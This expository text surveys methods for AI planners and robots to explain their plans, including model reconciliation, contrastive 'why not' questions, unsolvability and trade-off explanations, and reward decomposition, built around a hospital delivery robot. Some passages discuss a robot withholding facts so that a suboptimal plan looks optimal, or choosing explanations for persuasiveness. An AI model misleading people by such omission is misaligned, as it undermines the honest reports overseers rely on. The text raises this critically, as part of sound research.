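Computing time rose steeply with the number of differences. For one blocks problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences, about ten minutes with seven and nearly two hours with ten. In the rover problems, the minimally monotonic search took 34 minutes to an hour. The experiments ran on 2017 hardware, but each added difference still doubles the number of versions.

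Checking optimality takes up part of the computation, so the 2017 paper also tries a less demanding test that uses causal links. The plan must work in the corrected model, and the correction must either lower the plan's cost or make the plan the person expected fail. Every step must also supply at least one causal link. An optimal plan always passes this last check, since removing a step that supplies nothing would lower the plan's cost. However, a plan can pass it without being optimal, as the robot's corridor plan does. Each of its steps supplies a link, but it takes five minutes longer.

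The test that needed less computation was somewhat less accurate. In two of the delivery problems, it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five, so a person who heard them could still have found a better plan.

### What people did with the corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on people in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Rubble now blocks some of the routes on the map, and other routes have opened up.

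In one experiment, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, the robot's plan and the commander's outdated map, and marked the corrections they thought would convince the commander that the plan was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans. The 12 participants given no other instructions mostly corrected every difference between the maps, which amounts to a model patch. Another 10 were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

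So people can produce these explanations, but they gave short ones mainly when the instructions asked for brevity. The researchers suggest that the other participants saw no reason to be brief, since the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

Participants in both groups agreed more strongly that the map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many in the first group added explanations in their own words. Some compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. Some left out corrections that the commander would work out by watching the robot, which is possible only after the robot has acted. For example, a nurse who has seen the robot unlock the door doesn't need to be told that it was locked.

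In the other experiment, 27 participants played the commander. They saw the robot's plan on their own map and had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty. When they asked for an explanation, the robot corrected their map with a minimally complete explanation, a model patch or a plan patch.

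Participants who asked for an explanation mostly gave the right answer. On some of the 12 maps (four or five; the paper is inconsistent), the plan patch showed only that the plan would work, and participants tended to recognize this limitation. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

Participants who saw a plan that was already optimal on their own map still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, because they had trouble working out the best route even with the right map. Matching people's expectations also raised plan costs considerably. The robot's own optimal plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that were optimal on the participant's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, and compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

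This is decent evidence that people can use the right corrections once they have them, but the task was favourable. All the differences were on a map, where a person can compare routes by eye, and the participants were mostly in their twenties. The main accuracy results cover only people who chose to ask for an explanation, so they don't show how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement. Most importantly, the experimenters had supplied the map, so the robot had an exact model of what each participant believed about the building.

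### What the definition takes for granted

The robot does not know what the nurse believes. The 2017 paper acknowledges this problem but assumes that her model is available in the same format as the robot's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because supplying everything they believe about the task would be cumbersome for users.

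A wrong guess about what the listener knows makes the explanation useless. If the robot wrongly assumes that the nurse knows about the lock but not the log, it will tell her that handing over the medicine logs the delivery.

The definition also requires an optimal plan. Sarwar questions whether explanations need one, and notes that for hybrid systems, which mix discrete actions with continuous change, no algorithm can find optimal plans in every case. Many planners stop at a plan that is good enough. If such a plan isn't optimal in the robot's own model, the nurse will see this once all her errors are corrected. The robot could make the plan look optimal only by withholding the fact that would show her a better one. It would be more honest to explain that the plan works and give its cost.

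Finally, the theory assumes that a person with the right model will see that the plan is optimal. The nurse can check the robot's reasoning herself when there are two routes and a few steps, but with thirty deliveries and a dozen lifts, she could have every fact right and still be unable to tell whether the plan was good. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, addresses this gap between what a system can infer and what its user can. In their book on human-aware planning, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the model before explaining it, but say that the field is far from being able to model how much a person can work out.

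### When the robot is unsure what the person believes

The book describes several ways to explain a plan without knowing the person's model. One is to keep a set of possible models. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the nurse knows that the door is locked, and whether she knows that unlocking it requires a badge. This gives four possible models, and the robot's plan is optimal only in the one where she knows both facts. The robot can tell her both, which makes the plan optimal whichever model she started with. The book calls this a conformant explanation.

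With *k* uncertain facts there are 2ᵏ possible models, but the program doesn't have to check them all. It builds the most permissive model, in which every uncertain fact makes the task easier, and the most restrictive one, in which every uncertain fact makes it harder. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model and can be carried out in the restrictive one, it is optimal in all of them.

A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, which can be annoying. The robot can instead ask, "Did you know that the passage door is locked?" If the nurse says yes, the robot can leave that fact out. The book calls this a conditional explanation. The same approach lets a robot stop as soon as the plan makes sense to the person, even if they are still wrong about something else. The book concedes that this could be seen as lying by omission.

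A robot can also learn which explanations work. Many people read messages about the robot's model and then judge whether each step of a plan makes sense to them. A program learns to predict these judgements, and the robot picks the set of messages that takes the least effort to communicate among those predicted to make every step make sense. The robot then needs no explicit model of the nurse, but she has to resemble the people who gave the judgements. The method also chooses messages because people are likely to accept them, which is close to what worried Dazeley and colleagues. The messages are at least true in the robot's model, so the danger is that they leave out something important.

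If there is no data either, the robot can assume that the person's model is the same as its own but with some facts missing. When the nurse proposes an alternative, such as driving straight through the passage, the robot adds to that model only the facts needed to show that the alternative would fail, which here is just the fact about the lock.

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, attach weights to the statements in the person's model, which give each possible situation a probability. An explanation has two parts: statements to add, written ε⁺, and statements to give up, written ε⁻. If φ is the claim that needs explaining, the explanation must satisfy two conditions:

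*P*(φ | ε⁺) > *P*(φ)  and  *P*(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) > *P*(ε⁺)

The added statements must make the claim more probable to the person, and giving up the old statements must make the added ones easier to believe.

For example, the nurse may think that the passage door is unlocked because a porter always leaves it open during the day. Suppose the robot gives her belief about the porter a probability of 80%, and gives a 50% chance that the door is locked if the porter doesn't leave it open. In her model, the probability that the door is locked is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and so is the probability that the badge is worth fetching. If she accepts that the door is locked, the probability that the badge is worth fetching rises to 100%. But her model gives only a 10% chance that the statement "the door is locked" is true. If the robot adds that the porter no longer leaves the door open, this chance rises to 50%.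 The added information addresses her reason for disagreeing, which the earlier methods cannot weigh.

Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method on benchmark problems, not on people. They created the human models by damaging correct ones and gave the statements random weights. On planning problems, the program found an explanation within 500 seconds in 28 of 37 cases when the damage was lightest and in 24 when it was heaviest. They assume that the robot already has the weighted model and leave how to obtain it to future work, so a robot with no information about what the nurse thinks would have to make up the 80%.

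The 2026 paper on assistive robotics uses a language model to predict where the person's picture of the situation differs from the robot's, which the earlier methods had to assume. The model bases its prediction on the user's question and the robot's records of objects and surroundings. For example, the question "Why don't you just drive through?" suggests that the nurse thinks the door is open. Predicting what a person believes is a different task from giving reasons for the model's own plans.

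These methods all assume that the robot's model is correct. If a porter left the door open this morning and the robot's records are out of date, the robot will tell the nurse that the door is locked, even though she correctly believes it is open. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to dispute a correction and change the robot's model instead. The nurse can easily dispute a specific claim about a door because she can go and look. If the door is open, the robot can skip the badge and save four minutes.

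## Why this plan and not another

A nurse who accepts that the passage door is locked may still ask why the robot doesn't take the main corridor, which has no door to unlock. A causal link doesn't explain this, because it connects steps within one plan and the corridor belongs to another. Her question is contrastive, meaning it has the form "why A rather than B?", where A is the passage and B is the corridor. The alternative she has in mind, B, is called the foil.

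### The missing half of the question

People who ask why often leave out the foil, the alternative they have in mind, although the right answer depends on it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used in 1982 to illustrate this. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

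"Why are you going through the passage?" is just as ambiguous. If the nurse is asking why the robot isn't taking the corridor, it should talk about failed deliveries there. Failure rates in the corridor are irrelevant if the nurse is asking why a porter doesn't carry the medicine.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller draws on social science to argue that why-questions are typically contrastive: they ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when nobody states the alternative, called the foil. He also considers a contrastive explanation simpler than a full causal account. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Both of the robot's routes require it to have the medicine and end with handing it over, so the explanation can omit these facts and mention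 only what differs. Some philosophers disagree that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, for example, recognize why-questions that ask about an object's properties without comparing it to anything.

### What people ask about plans

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed animations of three plans to 15 people who did not work in planning. One showed a family crossing a river by boat, another showed trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and the third showed a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants watched each animation until they ran out of questions. They asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why", six were "what" and five were "how".

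The researchers sorted the questions into seven contrastive types and a remainder:

| Type of question | Number | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not being used? | 75 | Why fetch the badge? |
| Why is A used at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why fetch the badge now instead of taking the corridor? |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than being used? | 17 | Why don't you take the corridor? |
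| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | Why go to the children's ward before the surgical ward? |
| Why is A outside a time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 | Why deliver at noon and not during the morning round? |
| Why is A at this time, rather than at least some time earlier or later? | 6 | Why not leave ten minutes later? |
| Why is A not used in a time window, rather than being used in it? | 2 | Why is there no delivery between two and three? |
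| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | What does the green light mean? |

The seven types cover 151 questions, or 90%, but this share depends partly on how the researchers interpreted the questions. When someone asked why an action happened and named no alternative, the researchers took the foil to be the plan without that action. They coded the largest group this way, though some of those participants may have had a more specific alternative in mind. Only the 35 questions in the second row name an action that the person expected instead.

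The setting also matters, because people seem to ask for reasons once they can see what is going on. For two of the three animations, the instructions limited participants to questions about the plan's actions and decisions. Without that limit, 65 of 67 questions were still "why" questions. However, Krarup and colleagues cite a study of the video game StarCraft in which over 70% of questions were "what" questions, mostly about information the game hid.

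### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by producing a second plan that contains the foil. They call the method model restriction, and it has five steps:

1. The person's question becomes a constraint, such as "the plan must include the corridor".
2. A program compiles the constraint into the planning model, which means rewriting the model so that only plans that satisfy the constraint are valid.
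3. The same planner solves the changed problem.
4. Another program checks that the new plan is valid in the original model.
5. A screen shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences in colour.

The person can then ask about the second plan, add another constraint or go back to an earlier plan. The method only requires the person and the planner to use the same names for actions and objects. Unlike model reconciliation, it does not need a record of what the person believes.

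The second step takes a small trick. A goal lists facts that must hold at the end, so it can't directly require an action. The program therefore adds a fact that records whether the action has happened. For "Why don't you take the corridor?", the robot's model changes as follows:

| Part of the model | Original | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Robot is at the pharmacy with the medicine; passage door is locked | The same; "corridor used" is false |
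| Effects of "drive along the corridor" | Robot is at the ward, not at the pharmacy | The same, and "corridor used" becomes true |
| All other actions | As before | The same |
| Goal | Ward has the medicine | Ward has the medicine and "corridor used" is true |

In symbols, if *G* is the goal, *a* the action in question and Eff⁺(*a*) the facts it makes true, the new goal and effects are

*G*′ = *G* ∪ {used *a*}  and  Eff⁺(*a*′) = Eff⁺(*a*) ∪ {used *a*}

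Nothing else makes "corridor used" true, so every valid plan now includes the corridor. The planner returns the cheapest one:

| | Original plan | Plan with the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the badge | 3 | – |
| Unlock the door | 1 | – |
| Drive to the ward | 8 (passage) | 17 (corridor) |
| Hand over the medicine | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost in minutes | 13 | 18 |

The robot should therefore tell the nurse that the best plan using the corridor is five minutes worse overall. She knows the corridor is quicker, so the robot should add that failed deliveries there outweigh the time saved. Planning requires only the totals for the two drives, 8 and 17, but the model must also store the parts of each total separately so that the robot can give this explanation.

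### Constraints that miss the point

To forbid an action, the program adds a fact that is true at the start, must still be true at the end, and becomes false if the action happens. If the passage and the corridor are the only routes, forbidding the passage gives the same second plan as requiring the corridor. But if the robot could also take a lift, and that route was expected to take 15 minutes, forbidding the passage would produce the lift plan. A nurse who asked "Why the passage?" with the corridor in mind would then get an explanation about the lift.

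To answer a question like "why A at this point, rather than B?", the program keeps the plan up to that point, inserts B and plans the rest again. If the nurse asks why the robot doesn't drive along the corridor after fetching the badge, the second plan takes 3 + 17 + 1 = 21 minutes. The corridor now looks eight minutes slower instead of five, because the plan includes an unnecessary trip for the badge. This is the right comparison if the robot already has the badge, but it misleads someone choosing a route before the robot fetches it.

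A planner can also satisfy a constraint without properly testing the user's suggestion. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets to shelves, and a robot has to set up each shelf before anyone can use it. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner produces a plan in which Tom sets up the shelf, nobody uses it, and the original plan then runs three minutes late. The researchers wrote a stricter compilation that requires the action to contribute to the goal, but in the resulting plan Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. Ruling out detours like this would probably require a much longer search.

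### How long the answers take

Every answer requires more planning, so Krarup and colleagues measured the delay. They took twelve planning-competition problems involving space-station crews, crates and lifts. For each problem, they generated ten random questions of each of the seven types, 840 in all. They usually gave the planner three minutes per question.

On every problem, the median increase in the time to find a first plan was under four seconds. However, one question added almost two minutes, and another saved four minutes, probably because its constraint ruled out part of the search where the planner had been wasting time. The timings leave out 86 questions for which the planner found no plan within the limit. Thirty of these were among the 120 questions that removed an action, perhaps because some of those actions were essential.

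Constraints accumulate over a conversation, so the researchers also asked twelve random questions in a row about each of 30 problems, allowing the planner five minutes per answer. The planner could still find plans for 20 of the problems after all twelve questions. When a problem became too hard, the cause was usually one particular constraint rather than the number of constraints.

These delays are acceptable for someone reviewing tomorrow's schedule. A nurse standing in front of the robot may be unwilling to wait three minutes, but her problem involves just two routes and would take almost no time.

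### Two plans side by side

In a second user study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to question the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or the software stopped being useful. Ten saw the second plan with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw it next to the original without highlighting. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average, and the second asked 3.7. The median answer on a questionnaire about whether the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree" in the first group and neutral in the second.

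Both groups received a second plan, so the study shows the value of highlighting but not of contrastive explanations in general. It measured how people felt about the explanations and didn't test whether they understood the plan better.

A list of differences between plans leaves people to work out which difference matters. In the written comments, one participant wanted "the logic behind the reason" for an action, and another wanted an argument for using one thing over anything else. In the hospital, the plans differ in the badge, the door and the route, but the reason for the choice is the corridor's failure rate.

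Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, look for that reason directly. Their method is for optimization problems such as project schedules and university degree plans. Instead of producing a second plan, it checks whether any solution could contain the foil and be at least as good as the best one. For the corridor, this means combining three requirements:

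- The plan obeys all the rules of the original problem.
- The plan uses the corridor.
- The plan costs at most 13 minutes.

These requirements contradict each other, and the program extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would end the conflict. Here, the constraints are that the plan must use the corridor, the corridor drive has a cost of 17, and the total cost may not exceed 13. This explains why *no* corridor plan can match the passage, whereas a second plan would show only one attempt.

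The conflict also shows how the foil compares with the original plan. If the conflict involves the cost limit, as here, the foil is possible but worse; otherwise, the foil is impossible. If there is no conflict, the foil is just as good as the original. On the project schedules, finding the conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for solving the original problem.

### When the foil makes the goal unreachable

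If the nurse asks why the robot doesn't drive through the passage without fetching the badge, the planner has to look for a plan that uses the passage without fetching the badge, and none exists. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such cases to future work, so their software can only report that it found no plan.

That report may be correct without helping the nurse, who needs to know what makes a plan impossible. Fox and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that proving no plan exists does not explain why. Some planners can issue a certificate of unsolvability, which another program can check, but Krarup and colleagues do not find such certificates satisfying as explanations.

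In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues find the obstacle by simplifying the problem until it has a solution, then looking for a fact that every plan for the simplified problem must achieve but that can't be achieved in a more detailed version. If the robot's model ignored badges, every plan through the passage would still have to unlock the door, which the robot can't do without a badge once the requirement is restored. The explanation is "I would have to unlock the passage door, and I can't do that without the badge." *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to hybrid systems. There, "unsolvable" means that no plan exists up to a given length, so the explanation should mention the limit.

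Sometimes a task is unsolvable because its goals conflict. The hospital might want the robot to deliver the medicine, stay out of the corridor and leave the badge in its cupboard. The robot can achieve any two of these goals but not all three, so together they form a minimal conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues use minimal conflicts to explain why a task is unsolvable, and minimal corrections to explain how to fix it. A minimal correction is a smallest set of goals whose removal makes the task solvable. Here, dropping any one of the three goals is enough. Larger problems require selecting which conflicts and corrections to show. The main task in their user study had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections.

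All of these explanations require proof that no plan exists. Krarup and colleagues' planner ran out of time on 86 questions, and the researchers could not tell whether those problems were solvable. In such cases the software should report only that it found no such plan in three minutes, which gives the person a reason to allow more time or try a looser constraint.

### When the person's alternative is better

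The comparison of 13 with 18 is conclusive because each plan is the best possible under its own constraints. On larger problems, a planner often stops at a good plan that isn't the best, and the person's suggestion may then improve it. This happened with many of the random questions that Krarup and colleagues asked about plans for their harder problems. The largest improvement cut a plan's duration by 85, from 256 to 171.

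In such a case, the second plan is valid in the original model and has a lower cost, which proves that the first plan was not optimal. The robot should say that its search missed the better plan and offer that plan, rather than make up a reason why the first one was right.

A worse second plan does not prove that the foil is worse unless the planner is optimal. Otherwise, the planner may have missed a better way to use the foil, and the robot can claim only that this is the best corridor plan it found. The nurse may also reject the comparison because she cares about something the model leaves out, such as not disturbing patients who sleep beside the passage. Krarup and colleagues accept that a person may question every plan and still keep their own.

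A planning system should also say when an alternative is equally good, but a language model can get this wrong. In one of Lera-Leri and colleagues' degree plans, a student could have taken a programming course in semester 3 without making the plan worse. The researchers gave GPT-4o the plan and the data and asked why the course was not in that semester, which implied that there was a reason. GPT-4o wrongly replied that moving the course would break the prerequisite rules. The researchers' own method found no conflict and correctly reported that the alternative was just as good.

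### When there is no definite alternative

Someone who asks "Why did it take so long?" may have no other plan in mind. Krarup and colleagues can't express this question as a single constraint. They suggest using a series of narrower constraints, such as requiring two actions to happen closer and closer together, so that the person can discover how long is too long. This works for someone willing to explore, but they have to choose the constraints themselves, even though they didn't know what to ask.

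The robot can also propose the foil, the alternative to compare its plan with. To answer "Why that way?", it could find the best plan that avoids the passage and say, "My best alternative was the corridor, which takes five minutes longer on average." Because the robot names the corridor, the nurse can correct it if she had a different alternative in mind. To explain trade-offs, a planner could also pick alternatives that show what the person would gain and lose by changing priorities.

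Software can also suggest questions. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, members of the public struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers added buttons with one to three suggestions, and in the main study 62% of the questions in the language-model version came from these buttons. The suggestions also steered people toward one type of question. Many clicked to ask whether they could add any other goal while keeping the current ones, and these questions came to dominate the conversations.

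### Questions in ordinary language

Krarup and colleagues' software lets a person pick a type of question from a list and fill in the action. Sarwar built a similar tool for hybrid systems, and Lera-Leri and colleagues also use fixed templates for questions. Other recent systems let people type questions in their own words. A language model translates the question, and the planner or a related program still computes the answer.

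Two of these systems explain Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. The search mostly simulates promising actions, so it may have barely examined the alternative a user asks about. The system in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) translates questions into logical statements and checks them against the recorded simulations. The system in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the logic because experts have to adapt it to every new task. Instead, a language model identifies the type of question and the state, action and path the question refers to. If the search has barely examined the relevant action, the system runs more simulations before it answers.

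Lu and colleagues tested the translation on 21 questions about an agent crossing a frozen lake full of holes. The model, Llama 3.3, identified the state correctly in 20 cases, the path in 19 and the type of question in 18, but the action in only 15. This is a serious weakness for contrastive questions, because the action is the foil in a question like "why not go left?" The answers also had faults. In the sample they print, the risk of moving down is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next.

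Fouilhé and colleagues had better results with GPT-4.1 mini. They checked 100 questions from their study, in which people planned a family's afternoon, and the model had correctly identified both the type of question and the goals it referred to in 91. Most errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or a reply that skipped the planner's calculations. However, the researchers had switched off the part that translates new goals, so the model only had to match questions to a known list. If the sample resembled the study as a whole, the software had also written more than half of the questions. The model could be less accurate when a nurse asks about something new in her own words.

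These tests were small, and the best models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes than the much weaker ones tested. But even a rare mistranslation is hard to notice, because the planner correctly answers a different question from the one the user asked. If "Why not the corridor?" became "Why not the corridor tonight?", the nurse would learn that the robot does take the corridor at night, when fewer deliveries fail there. Fouilhé and colleagues' software guards against this by showing its interpretation of the question before giving the answer.

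The language model can also leave out part of the answer when it puts the planner's result into words. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the conflicting constraints behind each answer and counted how many appeared in its explanation. Given a plain list, GPT-4o mentioned 64% of them for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When the researchers also told it which constraints were connected, these figures rose to 84% and 85%. An omission can matter because the constraints conflict only when taken together. For example, a student may hear that one course must come before another, but not that the second course runs only in spring. The student then can't see why the first course has to move.

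Free conversation with a language model did not clearly lead people to better plans. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, 66 participants used the language model and 65 chose from fixed questions with template answers. The language-model group found the explanations more helpful, but its best plans averaged 20.8 out of 27 points, against 20.5 for the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The answers may have helped them, or more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned better.

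## What was given up: trade-offs between objectives

When the robot tells the nurse that the corridor is five minutes worse overall, it relies on the hospital's decision to count a failed delivery as 60 minutes. She may not know about that figure, or may disagree with it. She can more easily judge the facts behind the comparison, which are that the passage takes four minutes longer but fewer deliveries fail there. This is a trade-off, meaning that each option is better on one objective and worse on another.

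Some alternatives involve no trade-off. Suppose the robot could also use a lift, which takes 12 minutes and fails on 5% of trips.

| Route | Travel time | Failure probability | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 6 minutes | 20% | Yes |
| Service passage | 10 minutes | 5% | Yes |
| Lift | 12 minutes | 5% | No |

The lift is not Pareto-optimal, because the passage fails equally often and is two minutes quicker. If only speed and reliability matter, the robot can leave the lift out of its explanation. Choosing between the corridor and the passage requires a judgement about how bad a failure is.

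### The price at which the route changes

The robot can work out how much a failure has to cost before the passage becomes the right choice. If *L* is the cost of a failure in minutes, the two routes are equally good when

6 + 0.2*L* = 10 + 0.05*L*

which gives 0.15*L* = 4, so *L* is about 26.7. The passage is right only if a failed delivery costs more than about 27 minutes. Over a hundred trips, the robot spends 400 extra minutes in the passage and avoids 15 failures, which is about 27 minutes for each failure avoided.

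This number is more useful to the nurse than "the passage is best" because she can compare it with what happens on her ward. If a failed delivery means a colleague walks to the pharmacy and is back in 15 minutes, the robot should take the corridor. If it means a patient misses a dose of antibiotics, she will probably want the passage. She only needs to judge whether a failure counts for more or less than 27 minutes.

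The switch point also shows how firm the choice of route is. The hospital's figure of 60 minutes is more than twice the switch point, so people can disagree quite a lot about the figure and still agree on the route. If the hospital had chosen 30 minutes, a small disagreement would be enough to change the route.

The switch point depends on the predicted failure rates. If the passage actually fails on 10% of trips, the switch point rises to 40 minutes. At 15% it rises to 80 minutes, and the passage is no longer justified by the hospital's own valuation. The robot should therefore give the failure rates along with the switch point.

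### Finding alternatives worth mentioning

When a robot has two good routes, the alternative to the one it chose is obvious. But a robot that can turn at every junction and drive at two speeds has far too many possible policies to list. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a way to pick a few alternatives that show what the robot gave up.

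The designer first names the qualities that matter, such as travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and specifies how much each action adds to each quality. The planner's cost is a weighted sum of these amounts:

*C*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the expected amount of quality *i* from taking action *a* in state *s*, and *k*ᵢ is the weight on that quality. These amounts are different from the Q-values of reinforcement learning. For the hospital robot, the weights are 1 for each minute and 60 for each failed delivery.

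After finding the best policy, the program takes each quality in turn and searches for a policy that improves it. In outline, it solves

minimise Σⱼ *k*ⱼ*J*ⱼ, subject to *J*ᵢ ≤ θᵢ

where *J*ⱼ is the total expected amount of quality *j* over the whole trip, and θᵢ is a target below the current amount of quality *i*. During this search, the program gives quality *i* only a small weight, because the target already forces an improvement. The result is a Pareto-optimal alternative that is better on quality *i* and gives up as little as possible on the others.

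The unknowns in this problem are the expected numbers of times the robot takes each action in each state. Some constraints require the robot to leave every state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal, so that the numbers describe a possible trip. Others force it to pick a single action in each state. Without this second set, the best solution might be to choose between two routes at random, which is hard to explain and makes little sense for a single delivery.

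The hospital robot finds the corridor when it searches for a route that takes at most nine minutes. If it searches for one with a failure rate below 5%, it finds none, so it can tell the nurse that no route is more reliable than the passage.

If the program accepts any improvement, it may return a route that saves only two seconds, which is too little to be informative. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore set a larger target but let the program fall short of it at a penalty, as long as the alternative is still better than the original. They do not say how to choose the target and the penalty for a particular task.

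A template then states the gain, the loss and the judgement. For the hospital it would produce something like this:

> I could arrive four minutes sooner by taking the corridor, but this would raise the chance of failure by 15 percentage points. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the added risk.

The last sentence gives a judgement but not the relative weight of the objectives, although a listener can sometimes work out a limit on it. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If nothing else differs, the robot must treat one collision as at least as bad as 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 extra minutes of travel. Adding that figure to the template would save the listener the arithmetic.

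### Whether people judged plans better

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 106 people recruited online and kept the 99 who passed checks that they understood the task. Each participant received a price list, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to treat it as their own priorities. They then saw three maps, each with a plan for a robot delivering a package in an office building, and decided whether the plan was the best available at those prices. The plan was the best for half of the maps, while for the other half the robot had planned with weights that differed from the participant's prices.

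All 99 participants saw the plan's estimated travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives, with the gains and losses of each. Their odds of answering correctly were 3.8 times those of the other 49 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12).

Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so this result is easy to misread. The paper's discussion does so when it describes people with explanations as "3.8 times more likely to be correct". The published regression allows a conversion to probabilities. Its coefficients are 0.75 as a baseline, 1.34 for having explanations and −1.01 for a plan that didn't fit the priorities. Adding the ones that apply gives a number *x*, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For a typical participant and question, this gives:

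| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The plan fitted the priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The plan did not fit | 44% | 75% |

People with explanations were thus about 1.3 times as likely to be right when the plan fitted and 1.7 times as likely when it didn't. Both improvements are large, but the second matters more. Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at noticing that the robot had the wrong priorities. They were also about as confident on those maps as on the others, so nothing would have prompted them to check.

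The comparison doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. People without explanations had to imagine better routes from the map, while the others saw alternatives with figures and could add up the costs on a calculator. A plain table of alternatives might have worked as well as the sentences. The participants were also given a price for everything. A nurse would have to work out her own price before she could answer the same question. A switch point makes that easier because she only has to decide whether her price is above or below it.

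An explanation can also raise trust without mentioning any loss. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) showed 100 people messages such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." Participants rated these easier to understand and more trustworthy than the same instructions without a reason. Being the shortest route would also be a true reason for taking the corridor, but the study collected ratings and did not ask anyone to tell a suitable route from an unsuitable one.

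### Splitting the value of one action

A system that has learned its policy by trial and error may have no planning model to solve again with a new constraint. But it does have Q-values, which a designer can have it learn in parts. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) split the reward into named types and learn a separate Q-value for each. These add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the difference between two actions' Q-values can also be split by reward type.

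| Reward type | Fetch the badge | Enter the corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| Failures | −3 | −12 | +9 |
| Total | −13 | −18 | +5 |

The last column contains the whole trade-off, which a system can display as a bar chart. Sukkerd and colleagues compare entire policies, but this method compares two actions in one state, so it suits questions like "Why did you turn left just now?"

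The chart gets hard to read with ten or more reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose the passage also scored +2 for disturbing fewer visitors and +1 for saving battery. The +9 for failures is enough to outweigh the −4 for time, so the robot can leave the visitor and battery scores out of the chart.

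The parts are useful only if the system learns them correctly. One popular learning rule gets them wrong because it learns each part as though it were the only objective. If the robot can also wait at the pharmacy for a few seconds, the rule calculates the time part as though the robot will then take the corridor, for −6, and the failure part as though it will take the passage, for −3. Waiting therefore appears to be worth about −9, which is better than any real route, so the robot keeps waiting.

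Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world, where an agent standing next to some treasure kept driving into a wall. The agent calculated one part of its value as if it would fetch the treasure next, and another as if it would go for some gold first. Their own rule finds the best next action overall and updates every part as if the agent will take it. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values, at least when the system stores them in a table instead of a neural network.

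Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that a system that divides its reward into parts can act well while those parts misstate what its policy will achieve, so its explanations need a separate check. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used the older architecture for a simulated driver and checked that it learned about as well as an undivided one, which is a sensible test of the driving but doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate.

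Developers have found problems by looking at the separate parts of an agent's reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft in a simulator that speeds up learning with small "shaping" rewards, such as for slowing down or getting closer to the pad. Near the ground, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on these shaping rewards, when avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The agent still landed safely, so developers could not have seen the problem from its behaviour.

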